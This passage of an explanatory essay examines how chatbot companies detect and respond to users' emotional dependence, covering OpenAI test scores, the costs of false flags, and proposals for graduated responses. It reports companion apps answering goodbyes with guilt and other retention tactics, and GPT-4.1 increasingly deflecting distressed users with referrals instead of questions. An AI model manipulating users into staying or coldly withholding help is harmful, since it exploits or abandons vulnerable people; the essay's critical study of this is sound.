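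Later tests have mostly used simulated users, who reply to the chatbot's messages and try to get it to break the policy. The score is the share of the chatbot's messages that comply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026) report results from these tests, and *GPT-5.6* also includes a test for teenagers. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) tests voice models with prompts from real users and prompts written to probe the policy.

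| Emotional reliance test | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, May 2026 | 0.995 | 0.963 |
| Simulated users, August 2026 | 0.989 | 0.961 |
| Teenagers, August 2026 | 0.937 | 0.921 |
| Voice, real prompts, July 2026 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Voice, written prompts, July 2026 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

OpenAI found none of the four declines statistically significant, and it saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the two text models on real users. Still, four declines out of five don't suggest steady progress after October 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol with simulated users and on the test for teenagers. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna did about as well with simulated users as the models they replaced.

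Small differences in these scores can matter over a long conversation. If each reply independently had a 96.1% chance of complying, a 20-reply conversation would have about a 55% chance of including at least one violation. At 98.9%, the chance would be about 20%. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so violations should be much less common in ordinary conversations.

None of these scores measures whether ChatGPT can tell who is dependent. A model could pass OpenAI's October 2025 test by reminding every user to see their friends, without detecting dependence in any of them. A model that was cold to everyone could also pass, because the score doesn't penalise withholding comfort from someone who needs it.

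Evidence from outside the company suggests that this second failure should be tested separately. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. The researchers used a language model to label each message, then estimated how likely each chatbot was to respond to distress in ways such as giving advice, asking questions or offering comfort. GPT-4.1 tended to give advice and Replika to ask questions, while Character.AI had no dominant response.

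Chu and colleagues also examined GPT-4.1's conversations with 110 people who returned weekly for four weeks. When these people described inner distress, the probability that the chatbot asked a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. The chatbot increasingly set boundaries or referred people elsewhere, and it seldom challenged what they said. Chu and colleagues cite research in which replies with many referrals reduced people's motivation to seek help.

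GPT-4.1 is an old model, and the researchers ran it with minimal instructions, so ChatGPT may behave differently. The labelling also missed about two-thirds of the boundaries, challenges and referrals, although the same trend appeared with a second language model. If current chatbots behave the same way, they ask distressed users fewer questions as a history builds up, even though that history would make the answers more informative.

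### Weighing the two mistakes

A company can compare a false flag with a missed case by asking how likely the flag is to be right. If p is the precision, B the benefit of responding to a dependent user and H the harm of responding to anyone else, responding does more good than harm when:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

At the 12% precision in the earlier example, the benefit to a dependent user would have to be more than seven times the harm to a user wrongly flagged as dependent. A polite question might pass that test because it does so little harm, but cutting off an isolated person's main source of comfort almost certainly wouldn't. If a second check raised precision to 71%, the benefit would only have to be about 0.4 times the harm.

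A mistaken flag harms some users much more than others. A programmer with a full social life would easily dismiss a suggestion to call a friend. Another user in Nguyen and colleagues' study said she was sad to be venting to an AI because it felt as if she had no one else. If her chatbot became distant, she might conclude that it had tired of her as well. Users may also feel accused. When a companion chatbot repeatedly blamed the same user's romantic troubles on her own emotional patterns, she felt blamed and told it she didn't need rescuing.

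Missing a case can be far worse. In a lawsuit that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III alleged that he became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrew from offline activities before he died by suicide. Most missed cases would involve less severe harm, such as a year of poor sleep or the end of a friendship. But only the harm that a response would have prevented counts against missing a case, and nobody has measured how much that is. A company has separate reasons to respond to suicidal thoughts and doesn't need to establish dependence first.

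Abruptly withdrawing a chatbot can distress its users. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, users described losing a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues cite. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days after protests, and retired it in early 2026. In a study by Do and colleagues, distress on Reddit rose immediately after such changes.

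These companies weren't treating anybody for dependence, and users who chose to cut down might react differently. But a sudden limit would probably hurt dependent users most. A company that decides to restrict someone should give notice, reduce access gradually, offer another source of support and let the person keep a copy of their conversations.

### The company's interest in the answer

The company that decides whether Ruth uses its chatbot too much also earns money from her. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examined five popular companion apps with and without a subscription, and found many game-like rewards and "dark patterns", designs that push users towards choices that benefit the company. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (Julian De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) found that popular apps answered more than a third of goodbyes with tactics such as guilt or hints about what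 the user would miss.

An app that uses tactics to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye causes some of the difficulty stopping that its detector would look for. The obvious remedy is to remove these tactics for everyone. This doesn't require flagging users or storing their history, and it can't stigmatise anyone. It also isn't paternalistic, since a user who says goodbye has already said she wants to leave.

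A company sometimes has reasons to want less use. Someone who pays a flat fee and writes all night costs more to serve than someone who writes twice a week, so the company might present a cost-saving limit as concern for the heavy user's health. Fear of lawsuits could also lead it to flag too many people and refer them all elsewhere, which protects the company even when it doesn't help them.

Outsiders have few ways to check how safely a chatbot behaves. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and children in 2025, and the European Commission's research centre began studying young people's chatbot use in July 2026. But *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) notes that there is no repeatable method for comparing the safety of different companies' chatbots under the same conditions. OpenAI's scores can't substitute for one, because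 OpenAI chose the conversations, wrote the policy and did the grading.

### Graduated responses

Nguyen and colleagues propose that developers respond to recurring patterns instead of single remarks, and match the response to the behaviour. If a user keeps letting the chatbot judge her feelings or decisions, it could ask what she thinks before giving its own view, or offer several options instead of one recommendation. If the chatbot is starting to replace other people, it could encourage her to consider other sources of support. If she is repeatedly distressed about the relationship, it could remind her that a companion's behaviour, memory or personality may change.

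This proposal is more sensible than a single score for overreliance that triggers a single response. Asking Ruth for her own draft before rewriting the message to her sister would address a possible loss of skill, and it would waste about a minute of her time if the company was wrong about her. The proposal also avoids treating affection for a chatbot as an illness. Nguyen and colleagues warn policymakers against that and say detectors should not be used to diagnose people.

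They did not test any of these responses. The last one could backfire, because someone who already fears losing a companion may find a reminder that it could change more frightening than helpful. Responding to repeated signs also requires a stored history, and the system may flag someone repeatedly only because it keeps making the same mistake.

A cautious version would begin with a question and add reminders or limits only if the user wanted them. If Ruth answered that she was happy with her mornings, the company would record that and not ask again for some months, unless she later described failing to stop. The company could test this approach by asking a random half of flagged users the question and interviewing people from both halves six months later. Since most flagged users would probably not be dependent, the trial would also show how the question affected people who had never needed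 it.
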